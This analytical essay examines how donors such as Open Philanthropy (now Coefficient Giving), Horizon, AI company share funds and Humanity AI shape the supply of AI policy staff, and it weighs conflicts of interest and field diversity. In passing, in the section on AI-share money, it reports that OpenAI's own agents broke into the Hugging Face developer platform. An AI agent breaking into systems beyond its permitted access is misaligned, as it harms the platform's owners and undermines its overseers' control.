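In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) relayed the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then running an inquiry into how to regulate AI with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each of those three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

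Critics feared that the fellows were part of a network drawing Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued in Politico that limits on who may develop "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems.

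Either could be right, depending on who needs a licence. Suppose a licence costs $10 million. If every developer must have one, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion spends 1 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. If only developers of the largest models need one, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to build such a model, and then the licence protects the leaders from competition. A fellow who helped to set the threshold for needing a licence would therefore have mattered a great deal to both companies.

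Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellowships, had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI. The money was a grant, not an investment, but it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Because of these ties, Open Philanthropy could not claim to have no interest in how Congress regulated the two companies, though the ties do not prove that anyone used the fellowships to help either one.

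According to Lazzaro, many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, whose work on Senate disclosure forms exposed many gaps, as objecting that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That describes Blumenthal's fellow better than the programme as a whole, because a grantmaker, not an AI company, was paying. Stretton also objected more broadly that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. This objection is strong only if a donor's convictions count as an interest.

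Some of the coverage was wrong or overstated. Both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner attribute the congressional placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which does not cover members' offices. Lazzaro also calls the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy's published grant record lists the first fellows and their hosts, including Heinrich. Critics have a better argument in the same record, which shows that in that first year Open Philanthropy recommended grants directly to individual fellows and to some of their hosts, with no independent charity between the donor and the people it was paying. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently even then, but he had no organisation of his own to enforce that independence.

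Lazzaro also notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times what Open Philanthropy put into the first cohort. The comparison is useful for scale, but a fellow may be one of the staff who draft a bill and whom lobbyists have to persuade.

### How Horizon answered

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's relationship with its first funder had always been "really hands-off", and that Horizon takes no policy positions and does not pass any on to fellows. He said that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' sharpest critics. His examples of fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests and masks. These examples count against the criticism that fellows care only about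 catastrophe, although Zwetsloot chose them himself.

Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideological alignment. A person close to the institute added that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI and against effective altruism's more apocalyptic arguments. These essays are better evidence than the assurances because anyone can read them, but they come from fellows who chose to write, so a proper answer would require knowing the views of a whole cohort.

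These replies are more convincing on whether funders instruct staff than on how staff are selected. An organisation that does not screen for ideology can still recruit from a pool in which one view is unusually common, because that view led many people to the subject.

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken some. Offices of both parties evidently find the fellows useful. But the count is a weak test of donor influence, because the policy that most concerns the newspaper, export controls on advanced chips, has supporters in both parties. While he had a Horizon fellow, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced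 the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

The newspaper also found two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website that mention export controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. These placements show that fellows reach offices with real power over a policy many effective altruists support, but not that the fellows changed it, since both offices routinely handle export controls. Drafts and memos from before each fellow arrived would be more informative, particularly if they showed that the office had been undecided.

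### What a donor-funded course did to judges

The best causal evidence on a comparable programme comes from *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), which examines federal judges' rulings after they attended economics courses run by Henry Manne's centre. Pro-business foundations and companies funded the courses. The two-week course ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998, and the organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Manne raised some of the money by writing to eleven large corporations and stressing antitrust law. Within a few weeks, ten had sent $10,000 each.

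The researchers compared judges who attended the course in different years, rather than attendees with non-attendees, because those two groups already ruled differently before the course. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in order of application, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges were unlikely to have received different kinds of cases after the course. The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

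| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations, and 0.5 in the early years |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points in the short run, or 5 points on the most cautious estimate |
| Conservative votes in other cases | No clear change |
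| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points |
| Length of sentences | Up about 20 per cent |

A standard deviation measures how widely judges' opinions normally vary, so a change of half a standard deviation is large for a two-week course. Even the cautious 5-point estimate is substantial. Judges voted conservatively in 46 per cent of economic cases before attending, so the course could change their votes only in the other 54 per cent, and by this estimate it changed about one in eleven of those votes. Ash and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that Fox News persuaded 11.6 per cent of the viewers it could have won over to vote Republican.

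The results on drugs suggest that the judges were responding to the teaching and not just acting out of gratitude to their hosts. The share of defendants sent to prison rose by 8 percentage points for crimes that did not involve drugs and by 4 points for drug crimes, a rise too small to distinguish from chance in these data. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs. Judges who were only grateful to a conservative programme would have had no reason to treat drug cases differently.

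The corporations did not clearly get what they paid for. Manne had used antitrust to raise the money, but the researchers found mostly weak and uncertain effects in antitrust cases, though they had only about 100 to study. Sentencing changed even though the curriculum did not emphasise criminal law. A donor who funds training may therefore influence decisions without being able to choose which ones.

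The estimates have weaknesses. Some versions of the analysis show votes on the agencies already shifting in the three years before judges attended, so judges who were turning against regulation may have been more interested in attending. This earlier shift disappears when the researchers account for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended. The results on language and on the agencies depend on giving each year of a judge's work equal weight, regardless of how many cases it included. Because the comparison judges eventually took the course too, the method can't measure how long the effects lasted.

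For AI policy, the study is most useful because it separates the effect of training from the other channels. The organisers did not choose which judges came, and federal judges are appointed for life, so they needed nothing from the donors afterwards. Two weeks of teaching still seems to have changed how they ruled. Someone reading the list of speakers would have learned little about the course's balance, because Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservatives. But according to George Priest, who taught on the course, Manne gave the liberals uncontroversial subjects, and Paul Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment. To judge whether a course on AI is balanced, one would have to know who teaches the disputed parts.

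Training probably affects a fellow's office less than the economics course affected the judges' decisions, because judges vote on cases themselves, while a senator can ignore a fellow's memo. If a course made a fellow 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy, and the senator followed half of her recommendations, the senator's decisions would shift by 8 points. Many fellows also arrive with settled opinions about AI, whereas economics was new to many of the judges. Horizon's own training is mainly about how government works, which leaves less time to teach a particular doctrine. GovAI's U.S. AI Policy Program is more like the judges' course, because its participants already work in policy and return to jobs in which they have influence.

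The total effect of a fellowship could be larger, though. Unlike the judges, fellows are chosen by the charity that funds them. They will also soon need other jobs, which could make them less independent.

### Effective altruism as a political target

In 2023 the critics worried mainly that the donors' network would protect big AI companies. In 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for holding American AI back. In mid-September the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to force the armed forces into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) explains the campaign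 as an effort to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. President Trump had just rejected an international slowdown, despite public warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The movement's membership makes it easy to attack. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70 per cent of members leaned left, 75 per cent were white and most were young men. The attacks do not seem to have made the public less worried about AI, since a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity. But they matter for fellows, because an official can now cite a good candidate's donor as a reason to reject her. The Pentagon has hosted Horizon fellows, and Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship, announced two months before the attacks, depends on agencies run by the same administration.

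Hosts can also weaken a fellow's independence. A fellow who hopes for a permanent job at the Pentagon has a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, whatever her donors believe. If donors paid her last salary and her host may pay the next, she might avoid saying anything controversial, which would make her less useful to both.

### When AI companies' shares pay for the experts

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune, but much of the next wave of funding will come from AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than a tenth of all American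 giving. The estimate assumes that donors spend 10 per cent a year of $370 billion in new charitable assets, a figure from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

The spending rate is the weakest part of that estimate. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year. He added that donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade might spend much faster. Even $5.6 billion would be a very large sum for AI policy. A thousandth of $40 billion is $40 million, more than Horizon received in its first three years.

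Anthropic has already met its half of Berger's condition. It listed on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A month earlier it had pledged 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could lift the fund's share to 7 per cent, or about $158 billion, more than double its value at listing.

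Anthropic has not said that the fund will pay for policy careers. It mentions gifts to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It promises that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but that would not rule out a fellowship in a senator's office, because American law treats training as education. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and such companies do not have to publish the list of grants that a private foundation files with its tax return. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund when it announced the plan.

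The conflict of interest created by money from AI shares depends on whether the donor still owns the shares and who controls the grants. Suppose a fellow recommends a safety rule that would cut Anthropic's value by a tenth. At the listing price, the Public Benefit Fund would lose $7.5 billion, and the company that owns the fund would lose far more. An employee who had sold her shares and put the money in government bonds would lose nothing, although she might still have strong opinions and old friends at the company. The co-founders, who have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, fall between these cases until they sell or give away the shares.

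The starkest case is OpenAI's foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion. If the foundation paid for a fellow who worked on AI rules, the company's controlling owner would be supplying staff to the people regulating it. The foundation's officers might sincerely want strict rules, but a senator would have little way of knowing whether they did.

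A serious AI accident could also make lawmakers want many more independent experts while driving down share prices and wiping out much of the wealth that was going to pay them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI called in after OpenAI's own agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

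### What the donors reply

When Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it is "definitely not", and that it does not have the personal stakes in the rivalry between AI companies that others have. He argued that companies should not regulate themselves and that governments move too slowly, so philanthropy has to build expertise that regulators can later hire. He also told Asterisk's audience that he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his well under half the time. About half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own decisions.

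Berger is right that Coefficient Giving is not an arm of Anthropic, but it still has an interest in the company's success. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so many of the donors it hopes to win may own Anthropic shares. A grantmaker that wants to keep such donors has a reason to avoid funding people who would badly hurt the company, even if nobody mentions it. The best evidence that this doesn't affect its grants would be large grants to critics of Anthropic, made after those donors had joined.

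Berger and Reich disagreed more deeply about whether donors need the public's permission. Reich, who once sat on GiveWell's board, regards large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power, because it turns private wealth into public influence. He thinks it can earn legitimacy by paying for long experiments that a legislature may later adopt. Berger sees large-scale philanthropy as an extension of ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a good world. He pointed out that governments and markets neglect people who have no votes or money, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine.

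The vaccine argument carries over poorly to congressional staff. A donor who pays for a vaccine adds something that politics had failed to provide, but a donor who pays for a senator's adviser takes part in politics. Berger could answer that future generations have no vote either, and that they are among the people whom AI policy should protect. That is a good reason to pay for research on their behalf, which anyone can read and reject. It is a weaker reason for giving donors a say in who sits in the senator's office. Reich himself warned that the danger of donors dominating democratic politics grows as they try to change policy or strengthen the state. (Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, which did not stop it from giving Reich a good deal of space.)

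### Disclosure, recusal, pooled funds and public money

The easiest improvement would be to disclose more, since neither Senate forms nor tax filings list all of a fellowship's donors. Horizon could publish each fellow's host and subject, and name every donor who gave more than, say, 5 per cent of its income, including those who gave through donor-advised funds. Donors could also state whether they own shares in AI companies. Some might refuse to be named, and a charity that let them stay anonymous could at least publish how much of its money came from them.

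Naming the donors lets a senator discount a fellow's advice, but it doesn't make the advice more independent. After September's attacks, disclosure could also lead to a capable fellow losing her job. This is a reason to publish the names of the programme's big donors instead of matching each fellow to one donor, as if she worked for that person.

Recusal means stepping aside from decisions that involve a conflict of interest. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left the trust that helps to govern Anthropic because of a potential or apparent conflict, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Overlaps like this are still common. The trust later appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, according to Anthropic. A trustee can resign and keep his main job, but a fellow whose donors care about all of AI policy would have to step aside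 from the whole subject and could not do her job.

A narrower rule could work. It would keep fellows out of contracts, investigations and licences that concern a company whose shares paid for their programme, and would require anyone coming from an AI company to sell her shares in it and avoid work involving it for a year or two. She could still help to write general rules. But some general rules would affect only three or four companies, so an office would have to decide case by case whether she could work on them.

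Pooled funds combine many donors' money so that no single donor can threaten to withdraw most of it. Coefficient Giving has been moving in this direction. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, roughly a fifth of its total. But a pool gives little protection against a fall in share prices if the donors own the same shares. Suppose ten people each provide a tenth of a fellowship's budget, and seven of them give a fixed percentage of their Anthropic stock every year. If the stock price halves, the fellowship loses 35 per cent of its income, the same loss as if a single donor had withdrawn that amount.

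In a better pool, donors would sell their shares first and commit the money for several years, and a panel that neither they nor their advisers appoint would choose the fellows. The panel matters most because selection can bias a group of fellows even when every donor stays silent. The panel would need members who disagree about AI, and donors would have to accept that it might choose people whose views they think are wrong.

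Public funding would remove the private donor, and it would be cheap. At Horizon's 2027 rates, 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $5.4 million a year in salaries, benefits and allowances. The five technology companies spent almost 13 times as much on lobbying in 2022. But public funding would give politicians control, and officials who attack effective altruism could exclude applicants for their beliefs as easily as a donor could favour them. Berger also noted that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

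Congress would be the best place to start, because its members could hire their own specialists without depending on the administration they are supposed to oversee. A fund shared by both parties could pay for permanent AI posts on the main committees, with each party choosing its own staff. Private fellowships could fill gaps until those posts exist, as long as hosts know who is paying and donors have no part in choosing the fellows.

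## Whether the funding expands or narrows the field

Critics say foundations have narrowed the field of AI policy, while defenders say they have expanded it. Both can be right, because a subject can gain people while its share of the field falls. Suppose 100 people work in AI policy, 40 on catastrophic risk and 60 on other subjects such as privacy and jobs. A foundation then pays for 200 more people, of whom 180 work on catastrophic risk. The field has tripled, and the number of people working on other subjects has risen from 60 to 80, but their share of the field has fallen from 60 to 27 per cent. The smaller share may not matter much for research, since anyone can publish a paper, but it matters more for a Senate hearing with room for only five witnesses.

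### Six ways to measure breadth

| What might expand | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| People | Number working full-time in AI governance, counting each person once |
| Topics | Number of subjects with paid staff, and each subject's share of jobs and money |
| Political views | Applicants' and fellows' answers to the same policy questions |
| Disciplines and backgrounds | Entrants' degrees, previous jobs and demographics, compared with those of applicants |
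| Countries | Where entrants come from and which governments' policies they work on |
| Independent funders | The effective number of funders |

The effective number of funders accounts for differences in how much each donor gives. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the money. Five equal donors count as five. If one donor gives 90 per cent and four others give 2.5 per cent each, they count as only 1.2, because losing one of the small donors would barely reduce the field's funding.

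Programmes publish a good deal about how many people they train, but very little about those people's politics, disciplines or nationalities.

### The case for narrowing

The argument has four premises: a few donors provide most of the money, the people they fund belong to the same networks, those people choose who enters the field next, and their careers depend on the donors renewing their grants.

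Funding is highly concentrated. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about four fifths of the money from the three largest donors, which makes the effective number of funders 1.5. These figures include technical research, and counting smaller donors would raise the number slightly. Funding for entry programmes is also concentrated. Asya writes that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which has 11 staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, MATS and the Centre for Effective Altruism. A student could get careers advice, take a course, attend a conference and do a research fellowship at four different organisations that all receive money from this team.

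The best-known study of the networks is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team started in 2022 with the grantees of the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the grantmaking body of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange went bankrupt later that year.

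The study argues that these activities reinforce one another. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Her reading, friends and career all come from one community, which also influences how journalists and officials think about AI. Ahmed told Overthink that many of the people the team found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and its members posted much of their research on forums without peer review.

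This is good evidence of how the community holds together, but weaker evidence of how much of AI policy it accounts for. A study that starts with one donor's grantees will mostly find people who share that donor's interests. Starting with the Ford Foundation's grantees would have led the team to different people and different books. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the "AI ethics" community in depth, so they cannot show that the safety community is more closed than the ethics community. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that focuses on AI's current harms, and she is openly critical of the safety community. The research began before most of today's governance fellowships reached their present size.

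Later papers have repeated the finding more than they have tested it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their evidence for outsiders to challenge it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of how the field deals with anti-Black racism, calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and points to its overlapping funding networks. Both rely on Ahmed's team for this description, so they add little independent support.

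Coefficient Giving's records show some of this overlap. In its 2023 survey of 329 people, 11 per cent named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, among the four main influences on their careers. Five per cent named those of William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and 4 per cent each named those of Peter Singer, Bostrom and Toby Ord. Asya also tells the career stories of eight people, three of whom took part in programmes at Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Two attended the same workshop in 2022. Another went from an effective altruism group at Oxford to two summer fellowships, one at GovAI, and then applied for a job at Open Philanthropy. But Asya chose the stories to show that such programmes work, and the survey mostly covered people who already worked on catastrophic risk, so shared influences are to be expected.

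People who select newcomers to the field rely heavily on references from people they trust, which helps applicants who already know someone. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Part of the difficulty may come from the subject itself or the jobs they wanted. But people in the field say it lacks such experienced candidates, and the preference for familiar ones may be keeping out supervisors it needs.

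The claim about renewals has the least evidence. An organisation that depends on one donor has a reason to avoid subjects the donor considers unimportant. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to compare the topics organisations worked on before and after they gained or lost a large donor, and nobody appears to have done so.

If all four premises are true, even small preferences could add up. Suppose half of the people who could enter the field share the donors' view of AI risk and half do not. Those who share it are 1.5 times as likely to hear about a suitable programme, 1.5 times as likely to get in once they have heard, and 1.5 times as likely to have their contracts renewed. They will make up 77 per cent of the people who stay, although no single stage looks very biased.

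### The complaint from pause campaigners

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk also feel shut out. Campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that the large funders favour insiders, who advise officials and companies in private, over groups that organise the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the insiders' strategy on similar grounds, arguing that a technical community focused on existential risk warned of the danger before building a coalition with broad appeal. The article is about the movement's politics, though, and does not show how funders treated any particular application.

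Funders have other reasons to turn these groups down, including doubts about whether a pause would help and American lobbying rules. But advice from insiders could also lead funders to reject them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Some of them counted misguided advocacy for a pause among the safety community's mistakes. A grantmaker who consulted those experts about PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, would probably hear that it was not worth funding. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a rejection reflects favouritism, as the campaigners would say, or expert advice, as the grantmaker would say, because funders rarely publish the applications they reject or their reasons.

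The same interviews give mixed evidence on whether funding narrows the field. The experts disagreed more than an outsider might expect about big questions, such as whether the usual story of an AI takeover was the right one to worry about. But some also listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes, and a group whose members often disagree can still hear too little from people outside it.

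### The case for expansion

Defenders of the funding can point first to new jobs. GovAI's research team more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, and Horizon's 2026 cohort is more than twice the size of its first. Some of these people would have found policy jobs anyway, but very few institutions offered year-long posts in AI governance a decade ago.

Interest has grown even faster than the number of jobs. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. ChatGPT probably caused much of this growth by making millions of people think about AI for the first time, though foundations gave those people somewhere to apply.

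Many entrants, including many TechCongress fellows, had no background in policy. How much they broaden the field depends on where they go. A software engineer brings a new discipline to a congressional committee whose staff are mostly lawyers, but not to a fellowship made up mostly of software engineers. This partly reconciles Ahmed's account with the defenders' view, because the recruits she describes come from a narrow set of university departments, but government offices employ few people from those departments.

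Working outside universities has also had mixed effects. Transformer argues that by building their own intellectual community, people worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A fellowship that doesn't require a doctorate can accept Dana at 38, which few university departments would do. But a fellowship usually asks a supervisor and other fellows to comment on her paper, while an academic journal might have sent it to a hostile reviewer.

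Adding the Washington Examiner's count for Horizon to TechCongress's 2026 cohort gives 15 fellows in Republican offices and 14 in Democratic ones, not counting those at think tanks such as Heritage. People of different politics evidently want the fellows, but the fellows may still agree about AI, and one working for a Republican could write almost the same memo about chip exports as one working for a Democrat.

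Later funders vary in their independence. The money that Coefficient Giving directs for other donors makes the field larger, but it largely follows the judgement of the same staff. The OpenAI Foundation makes its own decisions independently of Coefficient Giving, though it is not independent of the AI industry. Besides its planned grants for AI safety, it gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October, an average of about $307,000 each, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Those grants are unrestricted and help local charities, arts organisations and newsrooms explore how AI could help their work, but they do not pay for policy careers as such.

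Coefficient Giving has also begun to fund a wider range of topics. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists its call for projects that would improve health and economic outcomes in a world that AI may transform. The call, which closed on 21 August, offered $10 million to $30 million in total for work that could include field-building and policy. It covers subjects such as jobs and living standards, which critics accuse the funder of neglecting. Even $30 million is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone.

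### Humanity AI and the second stream

The largest attempt to fund a different kind of AI policy is Humanity AI. Ten foundations launched it in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Its members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Several had worked on AI for years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2023 that Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and others had given at least $1.9 million to the Algorithmic Justice League. Its founder, Joy Buolamwini, did research on biased facial recognition that helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020.

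Humanity AI made its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government; the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil rights; the Council on Foreign Relations, for policy analysis; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project through which the research group Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America will host library discussions about how communities should use AI. Together, these grants gave $8 million to 12 organisations.

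In September, Humanity AI opened a further $10 million to applicants. Its *Open Call for Grants* (2026) says the money is for work on education, labour and the arts in which the affected communities set the agenda. Applications closed on 21 October, and no awards appear to have been announced by early December.

The two funding streams support different kinds of talent. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) says the first grantees are building "the talent, evidence, public voice, and public goods" that Americans need to shape AI. A teacher who learns enough to negotiate her school's rules on chatbots adds to this kind of talent while still teaching. Coefficient Giving's career grants, by contrast, are for people who want to change careers.

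| | Coefficient Giving's AI programmes | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| People they support | Full-time researchers, policy staff and founders | Workers, students, artists, journalists and advocates, some of them new to AI |
| Main topics | Advanced models, chips, security, international agreements | Work, education, culture, civil rights, democracy |
| Main risk | Catastrophe from future systems | Loss of jobs, rights and control, some of it already happening |
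| Countries | Many | United States |
| Money | About $400 million for AI safety in 2025 | $500 million over five years, of which it has announced $18 million in pooled grants |

Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving have application rules that favor different kinds of projects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, but excludes projects that only do research and those that mainly teach people to use AI tools. A fellowship like GovAI's, in which people spend three months writing papers, would almost certainly not qualify. One of the call's examples is a coalition of educators that holds an assembly to write AI guidelines for schools. That project would have had trouble getting funded through Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, because Coefficient Giving asked applicants how their proposals would reduce catastrophic risk.

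None of Humanity AI's 12 grantees is on Asya's list of the largest recipients of grants from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. The list is short, so the team could have made smaller grants to some of them. Georgetown University is the best example of an institution with money from both traditions, though the money went to different programmes. Good Ventures paid for a fellowship there in AI and cybersecurity policy, and the Knight Foundation, which is not a member of Humanity AI, announced in 2023 that it would spend $30 million on a new institute for ethical technology to inform policymakers. Among Humanity AI's grantees, the Council on Foreign Relations looks the most likely to appeal to both sides, because its work on national policy would suit a donor worried about either kind of risk.

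Humanity AI has so far had little effect on the market for policy staff. At Horizon's rates, each of its $500,000 grants would pay three fellows for a year. Humanity AI's whole first round was smaller than a single $11.5 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for IAPS. More than a year into the five-year, $500 million pledge, the pooled grants and the open call together come to less than 4 per cent of the total, although the member foundations also make their own AI grants.

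Humanity AI would add $100 million a year if it spent its pledge evenly. Coefficient Giving is forecast to give $1 billion in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. If the two other large donors give what they did in 2025, the effective number of funders would be 1.9 with Humanity AI counted as one funder, and barely different with its ten members counted separately. Without Humanity AI, the number would be 1.7. The newcomers therefore make the field only slightly less dependent on one donor than it was in 2025.

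### How separate the research communities are

The funders are divided much as researchers are. Broadly, AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, while AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could fail or escape control. Officials take advice from both groups, so whether the groups work together matters for policy.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics, then mapped who had written papers together, counting only authors with at least two. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent were within safety or within ethics, rather than between the two. If authors had paired up at random, with the two groups about equal in size, the figure would have been roughly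 50 per cent.

The two communities are separate, but probably less so than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had keywords from both sides in their papers. The separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if there are only two groups, so the researchers appear to have either left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice would hide some of the people who connect the communities.

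Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two sides is fragile, because 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the effect comes from a few prolific authors who connect everyone in the network, whatever their subject. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

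Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams, along with separate conferences and departments, as one of the things that sustain the divide, but they did not collect data on grants, so their study can't show that funders caused any of it. Specialists in any two subjects tend to write with their own colleagues, and the study does not compare this divide with the one between, say, researchers in computer vision and translation. A test of the funding's effect would compare researchers' co-authors before and after they received a grant.

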